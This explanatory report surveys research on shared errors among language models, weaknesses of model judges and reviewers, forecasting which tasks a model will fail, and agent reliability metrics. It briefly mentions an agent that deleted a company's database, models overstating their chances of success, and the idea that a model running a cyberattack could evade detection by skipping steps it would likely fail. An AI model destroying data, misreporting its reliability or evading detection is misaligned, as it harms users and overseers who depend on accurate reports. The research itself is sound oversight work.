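A person who doubts an assistant's answer can ask a second assistant, and a developer can have one model review another's work. Either check helps only if the two models make different mistakes. Two products with different names may run on the same base model, and a fault in that model then affects both. Models from different companies also share many mistakes, though the reason is less clear.

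### What a second model adds

Suppose two models each get 10% of questions wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of questions. The table compares this 1% rate with a joint failure rate of 5%, over 1,000 questions, on the assumption that when both models are wrong, they give the same wrong answer.

| | Independent errors | Both wrong on 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | 850 |
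| Only one right | 180 | 100 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 50 |
| First model's errors that the second exposes | 90 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Share of agreed answers that are wrong | 1.2% | 5.6% |

A person who tries both models gets no right answer on 50 questions instead of 10. When the models disagree, she still has to decide which to believe. If the second model reviews the first model's answers, it catches half of the errors instead of nine tenths, and the errors it misses have now been accepted by both models.

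Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for this. If the error rates are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between the errors is ρ, then

joint failure = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each have a 10% error rate and both fail on 5% of questions, the correlation between their errors is about 0.44. The joint failure rate cannot exceed the lower of the two error rates. For example, a model with a 5% error rate and a reviewer with a 10% error rate would both fail on 0.5% of questions if their errors were independent, and on 5% at worst, in which case the reviewer would catch none of the model's mistakes.

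### How often models agree on a wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers from two public leaderboards. One covered 349 models and 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and the other covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42.3% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second, compared with 12.7% and 33.3% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. This agreement was more common between models from the same company. It was also more common between accurate models, even after the researchers accounted for shared companies and architectures.

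Random choice is a weak baseline, because an exam question often has one tempting wrong option that would attract people too. The figures also don't include how often both models are wrong, so they are not comparable to the 5% in the example.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured joint failure directly on 67 newer models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. An estimate based on how often each pair of models failed together predicted 2.3%. Because 17 is a small number, a few wrong answer keys among those problems would change the result noticeably.

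Results for pairs of models don't determine how often a whole group fails together. Suppose three models answer four questions, each model gets two wrong, and each pair has one wrong answer on the same question. All three might miss the same question, and each might also miss a different one of the remaining three. Or each pair might miss a different question, with no question missed by all three. The pairwise figures are identical, but in the first case a person who asks all three models gets no right answer to one of the four questions.

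Question format mattered even more. Chen gave models the same 79 science questions with and without answer options. At least one model answered each question correctly when options were provided, but every model failed ten of the questions (12.7%) without them. A large group of models is unlikely to all miss a multiple-choice question, because some will guess correctly. People seldom give an assistant answer options, so multiple-choice tests probably understate how often every model they try will fail.

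Different models also tend to make similar errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.

### When the judge makes the same mistake

Researchers often use one model to judge another's answers. A judge that would give the same wrong answer will mark it as correct, so shared errors raise scores. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves for this reason. They underrated more accurate models, because a judge marks a correct answer as wrong when it would have got the question wrong itself.

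Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine judges mark written answers from 39 models without an answer key. They measured how alike each judge and model were as

(observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A similarity of 0 means that two models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would. The correlation between similarity and the judge's score averaged 0.84. Accuracy explains some of this, since good models tend to resemble good judges, but the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, after the researchers controlled for it. For example, Qwen2.5-72B scored its small relative Qwen2.5-7B at 71% and Llama-3.1-70B at 67%, although Llama did better on the multiple-choice versions (51% against 41%). In a separate comparison of 130 models, Goel and colleagues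 found that mistakes became more alike as models became more capable.

Adding judges helps less than one would hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one. Kohli converts the average correlation φ between k judges into a number of independent votes:

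effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that number above about 2.6. Even when all nine gave the same label, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. The panel's majority vote scored 72.0%, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge, and on two similar datasets the best judge beat the panel. The panel included older models such as GPT-4o, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones.

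Gorbett and colleagues describe a way to find some shared errors without an answer key. The researcher asks two models about a statement and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. But if both accept only the false one, they look consistent and the check misses the error. In tests of 15 open models, up to 37% of the claims that both models in a pair accepted were false, while the check could establish only that at least 11% were.

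### People whom every system fails

Someone who wants a voice assistant that understands her may need only one product that works. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, counted the cases in which every product failed. They used 11 datasets and, for each, three commercial systems from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon. As a baseline, they multiplied the three error rates, which gives how often all three systems would fail on the same case if their errors were independent.

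| Task and dataset | Error rates | All three wrong, if independent | All three wrong, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion in faces (RAFDB) | 28.3%, 34.3%, 38.8% | 3.8% | 15.2% |
| Spoken digits (DIGIT) | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| Sentiment of text (WAIMAI) | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 0.3% | 6.5% |

Observed joint failure exceeded the baseline on all 11 datasets. These systems date from 2020 to 2022 and each did a single task, so the rates are weak evidence about today's assistants. The study also tracked what happened when a system improved over time. Cases that both competitors had failed made up 27% of the system's earlier errors but only 10% of the errors it fixed, so most of the benefit went to people who already had another product that worked.

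Hiring is harder to assess because a rejection may be correct. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) used real outcomes from pymetrics, a screening company whose models assess applicants for many employers. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% were rejected from all ten. That figure means little on its own, because ten employers independently rejecting 72.5% of applicants each would produce the same result. The stronger finding is that the overall pattern of outcomes differed systematically from what independent decisions would produce.

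Kim and colleagues simulated the problem with 20 language models that rated real CVs. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose applicants at random, 0.3% of applicants (0.75^20) would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Some of those people may have been unsuitable for the job.

### Separating the causes

Models that have nothing in common can still fail on the same questions. Suppose a fifth of questions are hard, and each of two models gets half of the hard ones wrong and all the others right, for an error rate of 10%. Even if their errors on the hard questions are independent, both models fail on 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 5% of all questions, the same as in the first example. Knowing this doesn't help the person who asked both models, but it matters to a developer, because switching to a different base model wouldn't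 fix the problem.

One way to test whether difficult items explain shared errors is to compare models with people. Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items that divided the human annotators to a similar degree. This preserved the effect of difficulty for humans but broke any other link between the judges. The average correlation between the judges' errors fell from 0.391 to 0.060, so difficulty for humans explained little of the original correlation. Toups and colleagues got a different result with 656 images of skin conditions. On images that two dermatologists both got right, two diagnostic models failed together about as often as expected by chance. The excess joint failures came from images that the doctors also found difficult. The dermatologists' own errors overlapped even more than the models' did.

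Mislabelled items can make models appear to share errors, so the answer key needs an audit. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.83 between the errors of 15 small models on rough numerical estimates, or about 0.65 with measures less sensitive to extreme values. The audit flagged 5.5% of the questions, and removing them changed the models' average error per question by only 5.3%. Test format can also create false similarity. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, rotated the answer options given to 24 models and found that the largest shared pattern, beyond overall skill, followed the option letters and came mostly from one small model that preferred certain letters.

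Researchers have to train models themselves to isolate the effect of shared training data or a shared base model. *Picking on the Same Person* compared sets of models trained on the same examples with sets trained on separate samples from the same source. Error rates were nearly identical in both cases, but models trained on the same examples generally failed the same people more often. A shared base model had less consistent effects. On photographs of faces, models trained from scratch shared more failures than models built on a common base. The base model was trained on far more varied images, which may have made the models built on it less likely to pick up quirks of the face dataset.

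Similar training methods are the least tested explanation for shared mistakes. Goel and colleagues found that the trend towards shared mistakes was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, so post-training may contribute. But developers who use similar methods often use similar data as well, so comparing finished models cannot separate the two effects. A better test would start from one base model and vary only the post-training.

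Finally, models may fail together because they receive the same poor information. The index return in the Indian fund studies, for example, left out dividends, and asking another model about that record would probably not have helped. A shared gap in cultural knowledge can also lead models to the same mistake, as when all five models that Singh and colleagues tested mistook a Punjabi expression of relief that mentions bathing in the Ganges for a travel plan.

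### One well-tested model or several

A single model may be much more accurate than the alternatives, which weakens the case for diversity. Suppose developers concentrate their testing on one shared model and cut its error rate from 10% to 3%. If two products built on it make the same errors, someone who tries both gets no right answer 3% of the time. With two different models that each have a 10% error rate and fail together on 5% of questions, she gets no right answer 5% of the time. The different models would do better only if they failed together less than 3% of the time. Most people ask only once, so they would face a 3% error rate with the shared model and 10% with either of the others.

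A fix to a shared model can also reach every product that adopts the new version. *Picking on the Same Person* cites BERT, whose release improved language systems across the field. Separately built products don't share fixes this way, which fits the finding that their improvements mostly did not help the people whom every system failed.

Kim and colleagues' simulated job market gives this side some support. When each firm could hire one person and each applicant could accept one job, applicants who found work got jobs they liked better if all firms used the same model, because the favoured applicants could choose among several offers. Firms hired the best people when they used the latest models, which were more accurate but made more similar errors. This gain came from accuracy rather than from sharing a model, since firms in the markets run by language models did worst when they all relied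 on a single model picked at random.

Sharing an algorithm can cause harm that no single firm would notice. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, prove that a group's decisions can get worse when everyone adopts the same algorithm, even if that algorithm is more accurate for each member alone. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) objects to the power a shared screening tool has over people's prospects, and notes that more than 60% of Fortune 100 companies used the same CV-screening service. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) doubts that sharing excludes more people, but agrees that several algorithms provide more information than a shared one if the shared one is no better than any of them.

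If every product used the same model, a bad update would also affect every user. One new version of Amazon's sentiment system correctly classified 78 texts that all three systems had previously got wrong, but it failed on 78 others, which none of the three then classified correctly. If every product had used that version, users would have had no other system's answers to help them notice the new errors.

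The company that made a model is a poor guide for a developer choosing a reviewer. Using signals read from inside the models, Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and a second method of reading those signals showed no reduction. Measured differences between models may be more useful. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared the structure of 38 models' responses to unrelated prompts and picked groups of five that differed most. When these groups answered by majority vote, they gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups.

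Chen's results suggest trying the best single model first. Majority votes among three models were on average less accurate than the best of the three, because two weaker models could outvote it. On the mathematics problems, the best model scored 83.6%, and a perfect method of choosing among all 67 models would have scored 94.8%. On a separate set of questions, the methods Chen tried for choosing a model achieved almost none of the possible gain.

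Giving the reviewer better information may take fewer resources. In the fund studies, a short description of each data field helped the judge far more than the raw data did.

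## Benchmark evidence on predicting which tasks a model will fail

A second model can review an answer only after the first has written it. Knowing beforehand which requests a model will get wrong would often be more useful, because a person could then do those tasks or give them to a better model. An average score doesn't help, because it gives every problem the same chance of success and so has an AUROC of 0.5.

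Ganguli and colleagues argued in 2022 that a model's overall performance is easier to predict than its specific abilities. Researchers have since tried to predict whether a model will answer a given question correctly, using people's sense of what is difficult, ratings of what each question demands, or signals from the model.

### Questions that people find easy

People often assume that someone who can do a hard task can also do an easier one, so they trust an accountant who has handled a complicated tax return with a simple one. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues asked whether this assumption holds for language models. They tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, of which GPT-4 was the strongest, on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and reorganising information.

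One of their measures, *difficulty concordance*, is the extent to which a model's errors fall on the questions people find hard. *Task avoidance* is how often the model declines to answer or writes something irrelevant. *Prompting stability* is how little its success changes when a question is reworded. If a model did well on all three, a user could keep to easy questions, expect it to decline some of the hard ones, and not worry about phrasing.

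The models made fewer errors on questions that people found easy, but the larger models, and those with more post-training, made errors even on the easiest questions. They also avoided far fewer questions than early models did and often gave plausible wrong answers instead. People who checked the answers frequently missed errors on difficult questions. Rewording a question affected the newer models less, though some questions at every level of difficulty remained sensitive to it.

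The title overstates the case somewhat, because the larger models also got more questions right. Suppose an early model gets 40 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong and avoids 40, while a later one gets 60 right and 35 wrong and avoids 5. The later model is more useful to someone who can check its answers, but someone who can't gets 35 wrong answers instead of 20, and the share of answers that are correct falls from 67% to 63%.

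The early models' avoidance was not always a sensible refusal. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, a later study with the same first author, note that two models without post-training frequently repeated the prompt instead of solving the problem. Users are no worse off when a model stops doing this.

Some later models often decline to answer, as GPT-5-mini did on most SimpleQA questions, and recent models make fewer mistakes in short calculations. But human difficulty may have become a worse guide to which tasks a model will fail. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model with adjustable reasoning, on mathematics contest questions whose difficulty they knew from secondary school students' results. The correlation between difficulty for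 the students and predicted difficulty for the model fell from about 0.65 at the low reasoning setting to about 0.45 at the high one.

The model also wrote longer reasoning on questions that students found hard, even when it was likely to get them right. A user who takes long reasoning as a sign that the answer is wrong will therefore often be mistaken.

### Rating what each question demands

A question can be difficult because it needs obscure knowledge, because it needs careful logic, or because it is long. ADeLe (short for "annotated demand levels") rates each of these demands separately and compares the ratings with a model's past performance. Zhou and colleagues described the method in a 2025 preprint, and *Nature* published it in April 2026.

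The method starts with 18 rubrics, each for scoring one kind of demand that a question makes, from 0 (none) to 5 or more. Eleven cover mental abilities such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and identifying relevant information. Five cover knowledge, from natural science to everyday customs. The other two are "atypicality", which is how unlikely the question is to have appeared in books or online, and "volume", which reflects how long a competent person would need to answer it. Each rubric includes three example questions for every level.

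One of the study's examples is the Sally–Anne test from psychology. Sally puts her marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. The test-taker must say where Sally will look for it.

| What is rated | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mind modelling and social cognition | 4 | The answer depends on Sally's false belief |
| Quantitative reasoning | 0 | There is nothing to calculate |
| Unguessability | 50% | With "basket" and "box" as the only options, a guess is right half the time |

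Unguessability is an additional measure calculated from the number of answer options, without a rubric. The 50% figure assumes the question has two options. Atypicality also matters because the Sally–Anne test is famous, so a model could answer correctly from memory without working out what Sally believes.

Volume measures how long a task is, separately from how difficult its steps are. A test item with ten simple additions that must all be correct is harder to get right than an item with one, but it requires no more quantitative reasoning.

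GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 existing benchmarks, producing 289,944 ratings. The team then tested 15 models on the questions, and their accuracy ranged from 10% for the old Babbage-002 to 84% for OpenAI's o1.

To measure a model's ability on one scale, the team takes each level in turn and keeps only the questions on which no other demand is higher. They plot the share the model gets right at each level and fit an S-shaped curve. The ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%. One can write such a curve as

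P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(a − d)))

where a is the model's ability, d is the question's demand and k is the steepness of the curve. If k is 1.5, a model with an ability of 3 in mind modelling has about an 18% chance on a level 4 question such as the Sally–Anne test and an 82% chance on a level 2 question. Being excellent at arithmetic would not help it.

Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 for natural science and got 62% of the relevant questions right. That percentage depends on the mix of questions. The team estimates that repeating the 699 hardest ones 500 times would lower it to below 40% but leave the ability at 4.3. Ability is therefore safer than average score for comparing results from different sets of questions.

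The ratings also show that a benchmark's name is a poor guide to what it tests. A Chinese civil service exam meant to test logical reasoning also makes considerable demands on several other abilities. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the work for general readers, reports that one model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" test and below 15% on a more demanding one.

### How well the ratings predict failure

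Finally, for each model, the team trained a random forest (a program that combines many decision trees) to predict success on a question from its 18 ratings and its unguessability. They compared this with a random forest that used a numerical summary of the question's words, and with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned to predict success from the question's full text.

They tested the predictors on held-out questions from familiar tasks, then on whole tasks missing from training, and finally on whole benchmarks missing from training. These are the average AUROCs, which give more weight to the more accurate models:

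| Predictor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Summary of the words | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Fine-tuned Llama | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |

On familiar tasks, the ratings did no better than the fine-tuned model, but training with them took 4 seconds on a laptop processor, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for each fine-tuned predictor. The ratings had a larger advantage on unfamiliar material, where the summary of the words did no better than chance. Words that mark an easy question in one benchmark may not indicate difficulty in another, while a rating such as "needs level 4 logic" still means roughly the same thing.

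The forecasts were also well calibrated, with an average calibration error of 0.01 on familiar tasks and 0.04 on new benchmarks. The fine-tuned model's error on new benchmarks was 0.12.

Microsoft's summary reports about 88% forecasting "accuracy" on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. That figure probably comes from the AUROC of 0.88 that the preprint reports for GPT-4o on familiar tasks. On new benchmarks, the AUROC for GPT-4o was 0.83. AUROC measures ranking, so a value of 0.88 does not mean that 88% of the forecasts are correct.

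The results were weaker for reasoning models, which matters because most leading models now reason before answering. For o1, the AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of very difficult questions. If a model still solves many of the hardest questions in the collection, the data provide little evidence about where it starts to fail. They plan to extend the scales upwards, but the scales will keep needing harder questions as models improve.

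Five people rated a sample of the questions and agreed on a shared set of ratings, with which GPT-4o's ratings correlated at 0.86 on average. GPT-4o was also one of the 15 models tested, and its success was the easiest to predict. GPT-4o's ratings don't explain this result, because the fine-tuned Llama, which did not use them, predicted GPT-4o's success about as well (0.88). A more serious concern is that a rater may misjudge questions it cannot solve, which are the ones a stronger model is most likely to fail.

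Prediction may also not need all 18 scales, since the team got similar results with just six and some of the 18 overlap heavily. The others may still help to explain a failure. Only about 300 questions tested mind modelling to any degree, and all the questions were text, with no images or long agent tasks. On the project's website, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0*, the team publishes the rubrics and asks other researchers to apply them to new benchmarks, which could fill some of these gaps in coverage.

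### Asking the model for a forecast

The simplest method is to ask the model how likely it is to succeed. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate their chance of success on each of 1,140 Python programming tasks. The models attempted the tasks in a separate run. The team turned off extended reasoning so that a model couldn't solve a task before estimating its chance of success.

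Every model overestimated its success rate. Most still ranked the tasks by likelihood of success better than chance, so their estimates were somewhat informative, unlike the confidence of Apple's on-device model. More capable models were not generally better at this ranking. Stronger Claude models were less overconfident than weaker ones and appeared to rank tasks better, but most Claude models still ranked tasks less well than several Llama and GPT models.

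To see what overconfidence costs, the team offered models a series of nine work contracts. A model that accepted a contract earned $1 if its program worked and lost $1 if it failed, so accepting was profitable on average only when the chance of success was above 50%. The team chose tasks so that each model could do about half of them. Accepting every contract would therefore earn about nothing on average, but a model that forecast a 75% chance of success each time would expect to earn 50 cents per contract. A perfect forecaster would accept only the tasks it could do and earn an average of about 50 cents per contract offered.

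The models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates of success, so most of the bad decisions came from estimates that were too high. After each contract, the model received the result. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many contracts as before and made almost no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half by the fifth contract. It had become no better at telling which tasks it could do, but its existing ranking of them was good enough that being more selective increased its profits.

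A developer can use the same method from outside the model. If past records show that tasks forecast at 90% succeed only half the time, the product can treat "90%" as 50%. This correction fixes calibration but leaves the ranking of tasks unchanged.

Working on a task did not reliably improve models' forecasts of whether they would succeed. Barkan and colleagues gave ten models multi-step software repairs and asked them to re-estimate their chance of success after each use of a tool. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. Only four of the ten models could distinguish their successes from their failures significantly better after finishing than at the first step, and the reasoning models were no better than the others. An agent's rising confidence during a long task is therefore weak evidence that the task is going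 well.

Better forecasts would also bring risks. Barkan and colleagues point out that a model carrying out a cyberattack could avoid detection by skipping steps it was likely to get wrong.

### Effort and ability ratings

The wording of the question may be part of the problem. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to rate from 1 to 10 how confident they were in their answers, along with six other measures, including how much effort the task took and how able they were to do it. The 38 tasks covered areas such as coding, science, languages and understanding people. The researchers treat the ratings only as signals that might predict errors and take no position on whether a model experiences effort.

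Another rating usually predicted failure better than confidence did. High effort was most often the best predictor, followed by low ability. Across the easier and harder sets of tasks, the best rating for each model had an average AUROC 7 to 10 percentage points higher than confidence. This somewhat overstates the advantage of the new ratings, because the researchers picked the best one for each model after seeing the results. A developer would have to choose a rating in advance or collect marked answers first.

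Effort ratings predicted failure better than confidence or ability ratings on tasks that need reasoning. Confidence and ability did better on tasks that mostly require recalling a fact, probably because a model can retrieve a wrong fact as easily as a right one. Every rating predicted failure better on recall tasks than on reasoning tasks.

Effort ratings also looked less optimistic than confidence ratings. But an effort rating of 3 out of 10 is not a probability, so Bhattacharyya and colleagues had to convert it into one before they could measure its calibration. The evidence that effort ratings help to rank answers is more direct.

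These ratings came after the model had answered, so they are not forecasts. In a smaller test on the harder tasks, the team had models consider their confidence, effort or ability before deciding whether to answer. The table shows the share of correct answers among the questions the models chose to answer.

| Model | Had to answer | Could decline | Considered confidence | Considered effort | Considered all three |
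|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 mini | 38.5% | 44.8% | 45.6% | 45.7% | 45.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.2% | 32.2% | 35.2% | 39.4% | 41.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.2% | 44.4% | 45.7% | 46.9% | 53.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.4% | 52.5% | 52.8% | 53.0% | 53.2% |

The extra questions clearly helped Claude and DeepSeek. Most of GPT-5.2 mini's gain came from permission to decline. Gemini hardly benefited, even though its advance ratings contained useful information, because it seldom declined questions it would get wrong. Even with all three ratings, most of these models still got around half or more of their answers wrong, so the method would not make the hard tasks safe to delegate.

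### Reading likely success before the first word

A model's activations may forecast its success better than its own stated predictions do. Lugoloobi and colleagues had each model answer thousands of mathematics and programming questions several times, and marked the results. They then trained simple probes to predict success from the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Each probe learned one weight for each number in the activations. It multiplies each number by its weight, adds the products and converts the total into a probability of success.

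On mathematics, these probes usually beat predictors that used only the question's length or vocabulary, but their predictions got worse as GPT-OSS-20B reasoned longer. The team marked a question as solved if the most common of five answers was correct.

| Reasoning setting | Questions solved | AUROC of simple probe | AUROC from vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.63 |
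| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.58 |

A plausible reason is that long reasoning gives the model many chances to arrive at a correct approach or abandon one after the probe's measurement. The signal may also become harder for a simple probe to detect. A more complex probe reached 0.76 at the high setting, but it did worse than the simple probe at the medium setting.

The exact figures are uncertain because the model made so few errors. One of the three question sets in each average has only 30 problems, and at the high setting the model got about two of them wrong. If the sets count equally, a third of the 0.64 average depends on how the probe ranked those two. The decline is better established, since a similar one appeared on almost 3,000 school contest questions.

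The probes were still good enough to save money. The team built a router, a program that sends each question to one of several models or reasoning settings. It picks the option with the highest value of

p − λc

where p is the probe's forecast of success, c is the cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ sets how much cost matters. Suppose an expensive model has a 90% chance of success at a cost of 1, a cheap one has an 85% chance at a cost of 0.2, and λ is 0.1. The values are 0.80 and 0.83, so the router picks the cheap model. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the router matched the 92% accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B at its highest setting for about 70% less. On easy school problems, it sent the questions to a small mathematics model that was just as accurate and cost about a seventh as much.

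A poor forecast of whether a model will succeed does less harm when it is used to route tasks between models than when it is used to decide whether a person should check an answer. If two models would both succeed at a task, routing it to the more expensive one only wastes a little money.

### Access, cost and new tasks

The methods differ most in what someone needs before using them.

| Forecast based on | Access needed | Main cost | Evidence on new tasks |
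|---|---|---|---|
| Human difficulty | The question | A moment's thought | A rough guide in 2024, and weaker for one reasoning model at high settings |
| Demand ratings | The model's marked answers to a large set of questions | Running that set for each model, and rating each new question | AUROC of 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks |
| The model's own estimate | An ordinary chat or programming interface | A short extra reply | Needs no training, but every model tested on coding was overconfident |
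| Activations | The model's internals and thousands of marked answers | Many answers to train the probe, then very little per question | Lugoloobi and colleagues did not test transfer between subjects such as mathematics and coding |

Comparing AUROCs across studies doesn't show which method is best, because the models and questions differ. For most users, the model's own estimate is the only technical option, since closed models don't expose their activations and few people can run 16,000 test questions. A company that regularly uses one model for similar tasks can do better by grading a few thousand past answers and training a predictor on demand ratings, or on activations if it runs an open model.

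What such a predictor is worth depends on what happens to the tasks it flags. Suppose a model fails 100 of 1,000 tasks, and a company has people check the 200 that look riskiest. If the predictor's scores for successes and failures follow bell curves of equal width, these are the results:

| AUROC | Failures among the 200 checked | Failures among the 800 unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 20 | 80 |
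| 0.75 | about 50 | about 50 |
| 0.84 | about 64 | about 36 |

At 0.84, the company catches about three times as many failures as it would by checking at random, and the error rate among unchecked answers falls from 10% to about 4.5%. This improvement is useful for customer emails, but 36 unnoticed failures would be far too many for drug doses, so the company would still have to check every answer.

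The benchmarks behind ADeLe and the probes consist almost entirely of complete questions with an answer key, so they mainly reveal where a model lacks knowledge or reasons badly. "What will I get if I sell my fund?" would probably be rated as needing little arithmetic or logic, and a predictor trained on such benchmarks could well forecast success. The answer could still be wrong because the user never mentioned an exit charge, and rating the difficulty of the sum would not reveal that omission.

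## Reliability testing: repeated runs, altered inputs and representative use

Suppose two assistants each handle 100 kinds of request and get 90% of their answers right. The first always fails on the same ten kinds, while the second fails on any kind a tenth of the time. A benchmark that tests each kind once will score both at about 90%. A company could make the first assistant dependable by sending those ten kinds of request to a person, but that would not work for the second, because it is equally likely to fail on any request.

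Repeating each request separates the two, as the table shows for eight independent runs:

| | Always fails the same tenth | Fails any request a tenth of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Right on a single run | 90% | 90% |
| Right at least once in eight runs | 90% | almost 100% |
| Right on all eight runs | 90% | 43% |

The 43% is 0.9^8. Consistency sampling would catch many of the second assistant's errors, because its answers vary, but it would miss the first assistant's errors if that assistant gives the same wrong answer each time.

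Real agents show both patterns. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), an agent running on Claude Sonnet attempted 87 tasks five times each. It passed 24 at least once but only 12 every time. About a quarter of the variation in its recorded scores came from which run the benchmark saved. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave 13 agents three attempts at analytical tasks. On each task in one group, GPT-6 Astra either succeeded on all three attempts or failed on all three. In another group, 11 of the 13 agents did not succeed on all three attempts at any task.

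Researchers call the chance that all k runs succeed pass^k, and the chance that at least one does pass@k. *AgentWorld* (2026) estimates pass^k from n recorded runs, of which c succeeded:

pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successes. For eight successes in ten runs, pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2%, which the paper describes as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. However, an agent with a true success rate of 80% would satisfy eight users in a row about 17% of the time. The formula is correct on average over many tasks, but for one task with ten runs the only possible values are 0, 2.2%, 20% and 100%.

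### Four dimensions and twelve metrics

Success over repeated runs is one part of a broader scheme that Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrowed from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures are dangerous. Their motive was a series of incidents in which agents that had tested well failed in use, including one that deleted a company's database. They divide reliability into four dimensions, with twelve metrics that each run from 0 to 1:

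| Dimension | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order, and use similar amounts of time and money |
| Robustness | Accuracy after tool faults, after changes in data format and after rewording, each divided by normal accuracy and capped at 1 |
| Predictability | Calibration, AUROC and the Brier score, all based on the agent's stated confidence |
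| Safety | The share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule, and how mild the violations were when it did |

*Outcome consistency* comes from the share of runs, p, in which the agent succeeds at a task:

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline's agent that approves a refund in three out of five identical conversations and denies it in the other two. If approval is correct, the success rate p is 0.6 and the consistency for that task is 0.2², or 0.04. Four successes out of five would give 0.36. Five successes would give 1, and so would five failures, because the metric deliberately excludes accuracy. On the project's website, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the least accurate agent succeeds 16.7% of the time and has an outcome consistency of 0.80, while an agent with 79.1% accuracy has 0.81.

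With only five runs, the score can also overstate how consistent an erratic agent is. An agent that succeeds at random half the time should score 0, but its expected score is 0.20 because it will sometimes get four or five matching results by luck. In the first version of the paper, a mistake in the formula made agents look less consistent than they were by giving a score of 0 to any task without five identical outcomes. Several readers noticed the error.

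The *Brier score* combines calibration and discrimination. Ordinarily it is the average squared gap between stated confidence and the result, so Rabanser and colleagues subtract it from 1 to make higher scores better:

1 − average of (c − y)²

where c is the confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Take two agents that each succeed at 70% of their tasks. If one states 70% confidence every time, it is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.79. If the other states 95% when it succeeds and 30% when it fails, it scores 0.97, because its confidence also shows which results to trust.

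Rabanser and colleagues calculate the safety score by multiplying the chance of a violation by its average severity and subtracting the product from 1. An agent that destroyed a customer's records in one task out of 100 and was otherwise harmless would still score 0.99, so they leave safety out of the overall score and treat it as a separate requirement. The overall score is the unweighted average of consistency, robustness and predictability, using the Brier score to measure predictability.

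### Whether reliability lags behind accuracy

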